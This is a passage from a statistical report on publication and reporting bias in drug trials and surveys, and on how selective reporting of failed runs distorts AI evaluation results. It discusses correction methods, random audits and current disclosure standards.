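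Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. λ covers both possibilities because it depends only on which results were obtained and which were published.

### Failures published as successes

Of the 51 published trials, 14 had failed, but the researchers presented 11 of those as positive. In each of the 11, the drug did not do significantly better than a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. Judging by the articles, only 3 of the 51 trials had failed, or 6%.

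Suppose that a reader somehow knew the correct λ. Multiplying the apparent odds of failure, 3/48, by 2.5 gives a failure rate of about 14%, less than a third of the true 49%. The other methods also go wrong when they start from the articles:

| Method | Starting from the FDA's verdicts on the published trials | Starting from the articles |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27% | 6% |
| λ = 2.5 | 49% | 14% |
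| θ = 58, with 23 trials known to be missing | 49% | 28% |
| Worst-case bounds | 19% to 50% | 4% to 35% |

The correct θ gives an estimate closer to the true failure rate than the correct λ does, because it uses the number of missing trials. It implies that about 18 of the 23 missing trials were failures, close to the actual 22. But it still counts the 11 relabelled trials as successes.

The failure of the worst-case bounds is more surprising, because they are supposed to hold whatever the reason for the missing results. They allow for any outcome in the 23 unpublished trials but assume the 51 published outcomes are correct. Eleven of those were wrong, so the true rate lies well above the upper bound.

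A correction for missing outcomes therefore can't make up for wrong ones. If F is the number of published failures, P the number of published passes, and M the number of failures published as passes, the full correction is

true odds of failure = λ × (F + M) / (P − M)

Here that is 2.5 × 14/37, which gives the true rate of 49%. A reader needs both M and λ but can't get either from the journals. Without M, the reader would have to set λ at about 15, six times its real value, to get the right answer.

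Relabelling had less effect on the average size of the drugs' benefit. Turner and colleagues measured this as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Using the FDA's figures, the average was 0.31 over all the FDA's trials and 0.37 over the published ones. Using the journals' figures raised the average for the published trials to 0.41. Missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration and altered reporting for roughly 0.04. A small change in analysis can turn a failed trial into a successful one while barely changing its measured effect, so a pass/fail verdict is easier to distort than the score it is based on.

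Some openly reported failures had misleading abstracts. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 antidepressant trials. By its count, journals published 25 of the 52 trials that were not positive, but presented ten of those as positive. Another five reported the main result correctly but had an abstract concluding that the treatment worked. A reader who counted failures from abstracts would have found only the other ten.

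Reporting bias also distorted comparisons between drugs, because the share of unpublished trials ranged from none for fluoxetine to two thirds for bupropion. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* (Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud, 2012) estimated the difference between every pair of the 12 drugs. In 13 of the 66 pairs, the drug that looked better in the journal data looked worse in the FDA data. Missing trials alone changed the estimated difference by a median of 61%, and altered reporting alone by 56%.

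The researchers also used the journals' results for one drug and the FDA's for the other 11. When they did this for mirtazapine, its estimated probability of being the best of the 12 rose from 7% to 81%.

### Adjustments tested on the antidepressant data

A reader in 2008 would not have known λ. Researchers have since tested whether methods using only the journal data could recover the FDA's average effect of 0.31.

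*Novel methods to deal with publication biases* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) used a regression that, like the Copas model, relies on imprecise published trials showing larger effects. It fits a line to the relationship between effect size and precision, then takes the effect predicted for a trial with a standard error of zero. *Using the R-index to detect questionable research practices in SSRI studies* (Shakil and Schimmack) gives the adjusted effect as 0.29, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.35, which is much closer to the FDA's 0.31 than the journals' 0.41 was.

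Shakil and Schimmack came almost as close without a regression. They dropped published trials below a cutoff of 225 patients, which they chose with their own index of bias. The remaining 14 trials had an average effect of 0.34.

Moreno and colleagues called their regression method's performance convincing, but they had tested it on only one dataset. *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (Palmer, Peters and colleagues, 2009) reproduces their discussion of the method's limits. The regression came closer to the FDA's result than "trim and fill", a method that adds imaginary trials to make the published results symmetrical. But the regression might not suit safety outcomes, where a company may want to suppress significant results rather than non-significant ones.

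A different team soon got a much worse result from a similar regression on the same trials. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, estimated a separate effect for each of the 12 drugs and tested a regression and a selection model. The selection model assumed that less precise trials were less likely to be published, so it gave more weight to the imprecise trials that were published. The table shows four of the drugs and the simple average over all 12.

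| Drug | Unpublished trials | FDA record | Journals, uncorrected | Selection model | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Paroxetine | 6 of 16 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Mirtazapine | 4 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sertraline | 3 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average of 12 drugs | 23 of 74 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

On average, the selection model removed about 70% of the exaggeration. The regression overcorrected, estimating the drugs' effects at half their true size. Its slope was 1.7, so it subtracted about 0.26 from the result of a trial with a standard error of 0.15, which is typical for about 180 patients. But the slope was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.6, and some drugs had only one or two published trials.

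Errors for some single drugs were larger than the averages suggest. Journals had published every fluoxetine trial, and the uncorrected estimate was nearly right. Both adjustments made it worse, and the regression reduced the estimated effect to nothing. For sertraline, where three of the five trials were missing, the selection model removed only about a third of the error. Both models assumed that the bias worked in a similar way for every drug, so they corrected fluoxetine too much and sertraline too little.

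The journal data did not show which adjustment to believe. On a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the selection model scored 46.2, the regression 47.3 and the uncorrected model 48.3. These scores are too close to distinguish an average effect of 0.16 from one of 0.34 or 0.42.

The selection model also used prior guesses about the chance of publication, which Trinquart and colleagues centred on 80% for the most precise trials and 40% for the least precise. The actual share published was 69%. The researchers had access to the full record when they set these values, and an analyst working only from journals would have had less information.

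Detecting selection is easier than correcting for it. Trinquart, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), in *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, calculated how many trials should have reached significance, given their sizes and the apparent effects of the drugs, and compared this with the number that did. They treated a p-value below 0.10 as a signal of bias. The journal data contained more significant results than expected (p = 0.05), but the FDA data did not (p = 0.24). The outcome depended on the assumed effects, though, and when the researchers took these from the largest trial of each drug, the test gave a signal in the FDA data as well. In their simulations, a negative result was not very informative, and even a correct signal doesn't provide a value for λ.

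### Antipsychotics and newer antidepressants

Selection was weaker in trials of antipsychotic drugs. Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, found 24 trials of eight drugs in the FDA's records. Journals had published 15 of the 16 positive trials and five of the eight others, so λ was 1.5 and θ was 9. The average effect was 0.48 in the journals and 0.44 in the FDA's records, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

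The published failure rate was still badly wrong, at 0% when the true rate was 33%. All 21 published reports were positive, including those of the five trials that the FDA had not judged positive. (The researchers on one trial had published it as two reports.) With no failures in 21 reports, the 95% upper limit on the reported rate is 13%. A λ of 1.5 raises that to 19%, a deliberately cautious figure that is still far below the true rate.

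In one of the relabelled trials, leaving out one dose group was enough to change the verdict. The researchers had planned to judge iloperidone by patients on 8 mg and 12 mg combined, and that result just missed significance (p = 0.065). The published abstract gave the result for the 12 mg group alone (p = 0.047) and omitted the planned comparison, which did appear in the text of the article.

The FDA's verdicts were also sometimes debatable. One unpublished trial of ziprasidone counts as positive because the drug did better than a placebo, but it did significantly worse than haloperidol, an older drug. Reclassifying this one trial as questionable would raise λ to 1.8. It would also make θ infinite, because every remaining positive trial was published.

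*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, journals had begun to require advance registration of trials, and US law required companies to register many trials publicly. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals published all of them. Of the 15 negative trials, journals published seven with their negative results and two as positive, and left six unpublished. λ had fallen from 2.5 to 1.7. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's record, an exaggeration about half as large as for the older drugs.

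A reader of these articles would have seen seven failures in 24 trials, or 29%. The correct λ of 1.7 raises this to 41%, still short of the true 50%. Using the older λ of 2.5 by mistake gives 51%, because overcorrecting for missing trials happens to offset the effect of the two relabelled trials. A close estimate is therefore weak evidence that the method is sound.

The overall λ also hides large differences between drugs:

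| Drug | Trials in FDA record | Failures | Failures reported openly | Failures published as positive | Failures unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Levomilnacipran | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vilazodone | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Vortioxetine | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, λ was 1 and the journals gave the correct failure rate. For vilazodone, λ was infinite because the journals published only the two positive trials and none of the five that failed. Applying the average λ of 1.7 would have overstated the failure rates of the first two drugs and left vilazodone's at zero.

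One article pooled the data from the two relabelled desvenlafaxine trials, departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and reported a significant result. When Turner and colleagues instead combined the results from the two trials' planned analyses, the effect was 0.10 and not significant (p = 0.27), so pooling alone had not produced the favourable result.

The FDA's record is also an imperfect standard. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, notes that these comparisons leave out drugs that never won approval and trials that companies ran after approval. Ioannidis illustrates the effect of approval with a simulated drug whose true effect is 0.20. Companies run five small trials in each of 40 countries, and a country approves the drug only if its five trials average at least 0.20. If trial results have a standard deviation of 0.40, the trials in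 the approving countries will average about 0.34, even if all of them are on record. A register of tests on released AI models would have the same weakness if companies released only the versions that had scored well.

### Replications and simulations in psychology

Psychologists have no equivalent of the FDA's record, but they can repeat a study in many laboratories and commit to publishing the result. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) found 15 topics with both a conventional meta-analysis and a large replication of this kind. The average effect in the meta-analyses was almost three times that in the replications, and the two differed significantly on 12 of the 15 topics. None of the three methods the researchers used to correct the meta-analyses for bias substantially improved their agreement with the replications.

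Comparing meta-analyses with replications is a harder test than the antidepressant data because it covers many topics, but replications are a less exact standard. A replication usually repeats one version of an experiment, while a meta-analysis averages over many, so the two could differ even if researchers had published every result. But such differences alone are unlikely to explain why the meta-analyses' estimates were, on average, almost three times as high as the replications'.

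Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) tested correction methods on simulated psychology studies, where the true effect is known exactly. They varied the amount of publication bias, the variation between studies, and the use of questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable. No method consistently did better than the others, which helps to explain how a regression could do well in one analysis of the antidepressant trials and badly in another. Carter and colleagues recommend applying several methods and considering which of the simulated conditions best match the real data. To do that, researchers have to judge how the selection worked, because they can't determine this from the published results.

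### People who decline HIV tests

Surveys that offer HIV tests are closer to the pass/fail problem in AI evaluations, because each person has a single yes/no result and the researchers know how many people they approached. If people who suspect they are infected are more likely to decline, the infection rate among those tested will be lower than the true rate.

Bärnighausen and colleagues (2011) applied a Heckman-type model to a 2007 national survey of Zambia. Their excluded variable was the interviewer's identity, since some interviewers are better at persuading people to take an HIV test. The model raised the estimated share of men with HIV from about 12% to about 21%, which implies that men without HIV were about twice as likely to be tested as men with it.

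Nobody tested the men who had declined, so no one has checked the corrected figure of 21% against a full record. The correction assumes that errors are normally distributed and that which interviewer a man got was unrelated to whether he was infected. The second assumption could fail if persuasive interviewers worked in districts with unusually high or low infection rates and the model did not fully account for location. The survey had a better count of what was missing than the drug trials did, but no way to find out whether the missing men were infected.

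### Applying the lessons to AI evaluations

Like the drug companies in these studies, AI companies test their own products and usually decide what to publish. Whether a run counts as a failure can also depend on grading choices, much as whether a trial counted as a success depended on which outcome the researchers emphasised.

But the FDA comparisons were possible only because an outside body held a list of trials and their planned analyses. None of the AI evaluations described earlier came with such a list. When readers could count the missing runs, they relied on the evaluators' own figures.

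The adjustments also used more trials, and more similar ones, than most AI evaluations would provide. The 51 published antidepressant trials all compared a drug with a placebo over a short period and measured depression on similar scales. Two regressions on those trials still gave different average effects, 0.29 and 0.16, so there is little reason to trust a regression on the few dissimilar safety tests that a laboratory publishes for a model.

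Relabelling is at least as dangerous for AI evaluations, because failures are often rare. The running example has 16 failures among 800 reported runs, so a λ of 3 gives a corrected failure rate of 5.8%. If another 16 of those runs were failures that the grader missed or the company classed as acceptable, the reported odds should have been 32/768, and the same λ gives 11.1%. When failures are rare, missing half of them in the reported runs roughly halves the corrected rate, whatever λ is. Successful runs can also be wrongly counted as failures, as with the timed-out Terminal-Bench runs that had completed their tasks.

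This part of the error is easier to measure in AI evaluations than it was in the drug trials. Nine of the 11 relabelled antidepressant trials appeared in articles that left out the planned result, so readers could not correct the verdict themselves. An AI system's run leaves a log of what the system did. If a company shares the logs of its reported runs, an outside grader can check a random sample of the passes for failures and estimate M without seeing any of the missing runs.

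## Where a value for the selection odds could come from

Analysts can't estimate the reporting ratio, λ, from the published runs, so to get a single failure rate they need a value for λ from another source. They can borrow one from cases where researchers have measured it, ask experts, or infer one from what the publisher had reason to hide. Measuring λ for the evaluation in question requires checking some of the missing runs.

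### Borrowing a value from past cases

The comparisons of drug trials with the FDA's records gave overall values of λ between 1.5 and 2.5. In the running example, where an evaluator started 1,000 runs and reported 800 with 16 failures, those values would put the true failure rate at 3.0% to 4.9% instead of 2%. An analyst who uses them relies on three premises:

- Reporting behaviour is stable, so a value measured in the past still holds.
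- The evaluation resembles the cases in which researchers measured λ.
- The publisher does not change what it reports in response to the correction.

Reporting behaviour changes over time. In the antidepressant data, λ was 2.5 for the older drugs and 1.7 for the newer ones. AI companies also revise their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies and found that some commitments had become weaker in later versions without a clear justification. This is only indirect evidence, because the study covered what companies promise about managing risk, not which runs they publish. A defender of the stability premise can reply that λ doesn't have to be constant, because the analyst can use the whole range if λ has stayed within known limits. That works for gradual drift, but not if a company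 suddenly changes its policy on what to publish.

It is harder to argue that AI runs resemble drug trials. Even among the four newer antidepressants, λ ranged from 1 to infinity. The drug figures also describe whole trials that reached a result, while many AI runs disappear because of crashes and time limits. The best defence of using the drug figures is that taking the reported rate at face value also assumes a value, λ = 1, and none of the three drug comparisons gave an overall λ that low. This is a good argument against treating 1 as a neutral default, but it doesn't show that 2 is right. In a dangerous-capability test, where a stalled attack counts as a pass, λ may even be below 1.

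The premise that publishers don't adapt fails if the correction becomes routine. If readers multiplied every company's reported odds of failure by 3, a company that reports every run and whose system fails 2% of the time would appear to have a failure rate of 5.8%. It would have to withhold about two thirds of its failures for readers to arrive at the correct figure. The correction also increases the reward for hiding a failure. In the running example, removing one of the 16 reported failures would lower the uncorrected rate by 0.12 percentage points but the corrected rate by 0.34. Removing all 16 would lower both rates to zero.

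Companies can't adapt to a correction that analysts apply only to evaluations already published, and incentives don't affect server outages. A λ borrowed from earlier evaluations is therefore most defensible when losses are accidental and the evaluator and test setup are the same as before. For example, an evaluator that recovered every lost outcome in its last five evaluations could reasonably apply the λ from those to a sixth. Borrowing is least defensible for deliberate withholding, which can raise λ much higher than accidents usually do.

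### Asking experts

Franks and colleagues point out that judgments about which values of a sensitivity parameter are plausible have to come from outside the data, for example from people who know the field. It is best to ask them about quantities they can picture. Few could give a sensible value for θ, the selection odds ratio, but they might be able to say how many of 100 failed runs and how many of 100 passed runs a company would publish.

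An expert's answers have to agree with the published counts. Suppose an expert says that the company reports 40% of its failures and 90% of its passes, which makes λ 2.25. The 16 reported failures then imply 40 failures in total, and the 784 reported passes imply about 871 passes. That makes 911 runs, but the evaluator started 1,000. If the expert is confident about the 40%, the share of passes reported must be about 82%, which lowers λ to 2.0 and gives a true failure rate of 4.0%.

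When the start count is known, the expert therefore needs to answer only one question. With a as the share of failures that the company reports,

p = πq/a

An expert who thinks a is 60% gets a failure rate of 2.7%, and one who thinks it is 20% gets 8.0%. Experts could easily disagree by this much, because outsiders know little about how a company decides what to publish, and its employees have a stake in the answer. It may be more useful to ask employees which people decide what runs to exclude, and whether those people see the outcomes before deciding.

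Franks and colleagues suggest judging a sensitivity parameter against the effects of recorded variables. If task length is the strongest recorded predictor of whether a run gets reported, an analyst can ask whether a run's success or failure is likely to affect reporting more than length does. This comparison makes sense for runs lost to crashes and timeouts, but it is a poor guide to deliberate withholding, because someone who removes failures is selecting directly on the outcome.

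### Priors that more data can't overrule

A Bayesian analyst gives λ a prior rather than a single value. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses how likely each value seemed before the data arrived. Sander Greenland argued for this approach in *Multiple-Bias Modelling for Analysis of Observational Data* (2005). In this view, a conventional analysis already has a prior, one that assigns all the probability to zero bias, and using a spread of plausible values is at least more honest than that.

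The prior on λ stays important however much data there is, whereas two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will end up agreeing if they toss it often enough. As shown earlier, a 2% failure rate with a λ of 1 and a 10% failure rate with a λ of 5.4 make any set of reports equally probable. An analyst who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely will still think so after a million runs, and one who gives the second case a 10% chance will stay at 10%.

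The statistician Paul Gustafson has studied such models in general. The reported outcomes depend on λ only through q, the reported failure rate. For any given q, they therefore leave the analyst's beliefs about λ unchanged:

Pr(λ | q, reported outcomes) = Pr(λ | q)

Suppose an analyst's prior for λ is centred on 2, with 95% of the probability between 1 and 4, and 2% of reported runs are failures. The table shows the resulting 95% interval for the true failure rate, assuming that log λ is normally distributed and that the start count is unknown.

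| Reported runs | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|
| 800 | 1.7% to 8.7% |
| 8,000 | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 80,000 | 2.0% to 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% to 7.5% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in reported runs. After that, the width of the interval depends only on the prior. An analyst whose prior ran from 1 to 10 would get an upper limit of about 17% no matter how many runs the evaluator reported.

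Reported data can change beliefs about λ indirectly. Someone who was sure that the system fails about 10% of the time, and then sees a reported failure rate of 2%, should conclude that λ is a little above 5. But this conclusion depends on the earlier belief about p, and more reported data won't improve it once q is known precisely.

Gustafson and Greenland defended intervals based on a prior in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2009). If the prior matches how λ really varies across evaluators, 95% intervals based on it will contain the true rate in about 95% of evaluations. This is a sensible standard, but we can't check whether a prior meets it until someone has measured λ for many AI evaluators.

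Analysts should also be suspicious if the data seem to narrow λ, because the information may come from the assumed shape of a distribution, as in the Heckman model. In one clinical trial, Scharfstein and colleagues (2003) rejected a model of this kind because its fit to the observed data implied an implausibly large selection bias. Franks and colleagues warn that a researcher who tries many such models can pick the one that best supports the desired conclusion and present it as the main analysis.

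### What silence implies

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers should assume the worst when a seller stays silent, if they know that the seller has the information and can disclose it credibly at no cost.

Suppose several companies have tested their models, and every failure rate from 0% to 10% is equally likely. If they all stayed silent, readers would assume an average of 5%, so companies with lower rates would gain by publishing. The companies still silent would then average 7.5%, which gives those between 5% and 7.5% a reason to publish too. This continues until only a company with a rate of 10% has nothing to gain by publishing.

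The same reasoning applies to single runs. If readers know that the company has outcomes for all 200 missing runs and could publish them without difficulty, they should count every one as a failure, which puts p at 21.6%, the top of the worst-case bounds. The company would then publish any passes among those runs. If λ is 3, about 158 of the 200 missing runs were passes. A company that left out so many passes was probably not choosing runs purely to look good. It may have lost those outcomes, had difficulty publishing them, or expected readers not to mind.

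An evaluator who leaves failed runs unreported may be realistic in expecting readers not to mind. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who received no report from a sender weren't sceptical enough about what the sender was hiding.

The argument also fails if readers don't know whether the company ran a test at all, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A company with a bad result can then pass for one that has no result. If failure rates span the same range but there is only a 50% chance that a given company has tested its model, companies with rates above 5.9% stay silent. Readers who reason correctly assume that a silent company has a rate of 5.9% on average, which is the weighted average of 5% for companies that never ran the test and 7.9% for those hiding a result. They would therefore assume the same 5.9% for a silent company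 whose true rate is 10%.

A developer can hide less when readers are more certain that the evaluation took place. If readers put the chance at 90%, the cutoff rises to 7.6%, and at 99% it rises to 9.1%. Announcing that an evaluation took place therefore gives readers useful information even if the developer uses its review rights to block the findings.

Hyun Song Shin modelled a company that shows only its successes in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003). Outsiders know how many projects the company has, but not how many of the outcomes it has learned. A missing project may have failed, or its outcome may still be unknown. For AI runs, let k be the chance that the company learns a run's outcome. If the company publishes every pass it knows about and no failures, the share of runs that appear as published passes is k(1 − p), so

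p = 1 − (published passes / runs started) / k

Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs and publishes 800 passes and no failures, and its records show that 920 runs reached a verdict. Then k is 0.92 and p is 13.0%. The company must be withholding 120 verdicts, all of them failures. At the same rate, the 80 runs without a verdict would add about ten more failures. Without the number of verdicts, readers know only that k is between 0.8 and 1, which allows any failure rate from 0% to 20%.

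Incentives alone therefore don't supply a value of λ. Shin's method needs a count of verdicts, and it assumes that runs without a verdict fail as often as runs with one. It also doesn't fit the running example, where the company published 16 failures.

### Auditing a random sample of the missing runs

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz solved a similar problem for surveys in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). They proposed mailing everyone a cheap questionnaire and then interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't reply. If interviewers visit one in four nonrespondents, each answer is counted four times because it represents four people.

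An auditor can treat missing runs in the same way. Suppose that an auditor picks 50 of the 200 missing runs at random, reads their logs and finds ten failures. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ten failures in 50 runs is 20%, so the 200 missing runs contain about 40 failures.
2. Adding the 16 reported failures gives 56 in 1,000 runs, so p is about 5.6%.
3. The evaluator reported 16 of the 56 failures (28.6%) and 784 of the 944 passes (83.1%), so λ is about 2.9.

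The auditor's sample could be unusually good or bad by chance, so ten failures in 50 runs is compatible with a failure rate of roughly 10% to 34% among all the missing runs. That gives a 95% range of about 3.6% to 8.3% for p and 1.8 to 4.5 for λ. The range for p is less than a quarter as wide as the worst-case bounds of 1.6% to 21.6%, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about why the runs were missing.

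This audit would not show whether the system meets a buyer's 5% limit. That limit corresponds to a 17% failure rate among the missing runs, and the audit found 20%. If the rate stayed at 20% in a larger sample, the auditor would need to check about 155 of the 200 runs to be confident that it was above 17%. A clearer result would require fewer checks. For example, if none of the 50 runs had failed, the 95% upper limit on p would be about 2.8%, which is below 5%.

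The method depends on three conditions:

- The log of runs must be complete. Suppose the company deletes 30 of the 40 unreported failures from the log. The auditor then sees 170 missing runs, of which ten failed, and on average would estimate p at 2.7% instead of 5.6%. Comparing the log with billing records for computing time could reveal such deletions.
- Someone other than the publisher must choose the runs at random. With about 160 passes among the missing runs, a company could easily hand over 50 runs without a single failure.
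- The grader must be independent. A company that classed failures as acceptable in its published results could do the same in the audit. The auditor should also regrade some of the reported passes.

Some outcomes will remain unknown. If the company can't produce logs for five of the 50 chosen runs, and the other 45 include ten failures, the auditor can count the five first as passes and then as failures. The estimate of p is then between 5.6% and 7.6%, before allowing for chance. A run that crashed early has no outcome. The auditor could run the task again, but the new result can replace the missing one only if the crash was unrelated to how the run was going. An audit is therefore most informative about runs that finished but that the company left ungraded, excluded or withheld.

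The measured λ is specific to the audited evaluation. Applying 2.9 to the company's next test again assumes that the company's behaviour is stable, but a company that expects an audit may publish more of its failures than usual. An auditor who wants a value that also holds for other evaluations should wait until the company has published them, then randomly select which ones to audit.

### What each disclosure would add

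The table compares several disclosures for the running example.

| What readers learn | Range for p | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Reported results only | 0% to 100% | – |
| Number of runs started | 1.6% to 21.6% | The count is honest |
| Start count and reasons, with 150 runs lost to outages | 1.9% to 6.9% | Those 150 runs would have failed as often as the reported ones |
| Start count and a random audit of 50 missing runs | 3.6% to 8.3% (95% range) | The log is complete and the grading is sound |

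The number of runs started takes almost no effort to publish, reveals no dangerous information, and rules out more values of p than any other item. Reasons for exclusion narrow the range further, but only as far as readers trust the classification. An analyst who doubts the stated reasons can apply Rubinstein and colleagues' bounds, trying several values for the share of losses that were related to the outcome.

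In advance registration, the evaluator tells an outside body before testing starts which tasks it will use, how many runs it plans and which runs it will exclude. This doesn't narrow the range by itself, but it makes the start count more believable, because the evaluator can't reduce the planned number after seeing the results. Registration also reveals evaluations whose results are never published. In Dye's model, doubt about whether a test exists protects companies that stay silent, and registration removes that doubt.

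*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices affect the ranking of prediction models, shows what registration involves in practice. The researchers logged 147 amendments, kept every negative result, and stopped and redid four defective launches. That many changes would be a problem if they were unrecorded, but the log lets readers check whether a change came before or after the results it affected.

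### What current standards and laws ask for

Several organisations have published guidance on reporting AI evaluations. *Best Practice* (2026) comes closest to recommending a complete record of runs. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to keep full logs, to label each run as a debugging, development or final run, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. When something breaks, they should document the problem and decide whether to rerun the affected part. It also calls preregistration best practice.

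An evaluator who followed this advice would have most of what an auditor needs, but the advice to keep logs doesn't extend to publishing the number of runs started. The labels also help only if the evaluator assigns them before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, the evaluator could relabel a failed final run as a debugging run. The document covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of agents and of how models tend to behave, where missing runs may matter most.

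*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report that meets the criteria in full gives the number of runs included in its statistics, which may be smaller than the number started. A run is one pass through the whole test, so a company that made 12 passes and averaged the best ten could truthfully report ten runs.

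Other STREAM criteria cover some of the reasons for missing outcomes. Reports should explain how the evaluator handled ambiguous questions and how much refusals affected the results. They should also say whether the company decided in advance what result would disprove its conclusions. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' model answers, the graders excluded 7% of responses because they could not agree. A reader can use that figure to calculate worst-case bounds on the failure rate, which are 7 percentage points apart.

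Companies do not yet fully meet even these criteria. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed, against STREAM. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each report met at least partly. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports, including the one on stating what would disprove a report's conclusions. On a virology test that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals.

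These scores measure how much a company discloses about its method, so they are not estimates of λ. Whatever its score, a report could omit failed runs or include every run. But the differences between the three companies are another reason to doubt that one company's reporting habits represent another's.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report how results vary between runs of the same task. If an evaluator published every result separately, readers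 could see when a task had four results instead of the planned five, unless a replacement run hid the loss.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to publish their purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, but not the number of failed, excluded or missing runs. It recommends confidence intervals, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If the evaluator had asked 120 questions and dropped 20, the interval would be the same, but the model's score on all 120 could be as low as 69%.

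*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that releasing logs from internal evaluations, with controlled access, should be the default. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring companies to give approved government bodies their results from before and after adding safeguards. STREAM already lets companies keep sensitive details out of public reports if an independent body confirms it has seen them. The same body could confirm how many runs were started and audit a sample of the missing ones.

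The law requires less than this. In the EU, companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on each model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to estimate a low failure rate. If 56 of 1,000 runs failed, five runs chosen at random would include no failure about 75% of the time. However, the office can ask for more samples, and a request for a larger sample drawn from all the runs started would amount to an audit. The code also requires signatories to have outside evaluators test most models, and those evaluators could do the checking instead of the company.

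California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not require them to disclose how many runs they started or excluded. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a company that deliberately hid failures. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised in its framework to publish the number of runs it started could therefore be fined for leaving that number out, but the law does not require companies to make that promise.
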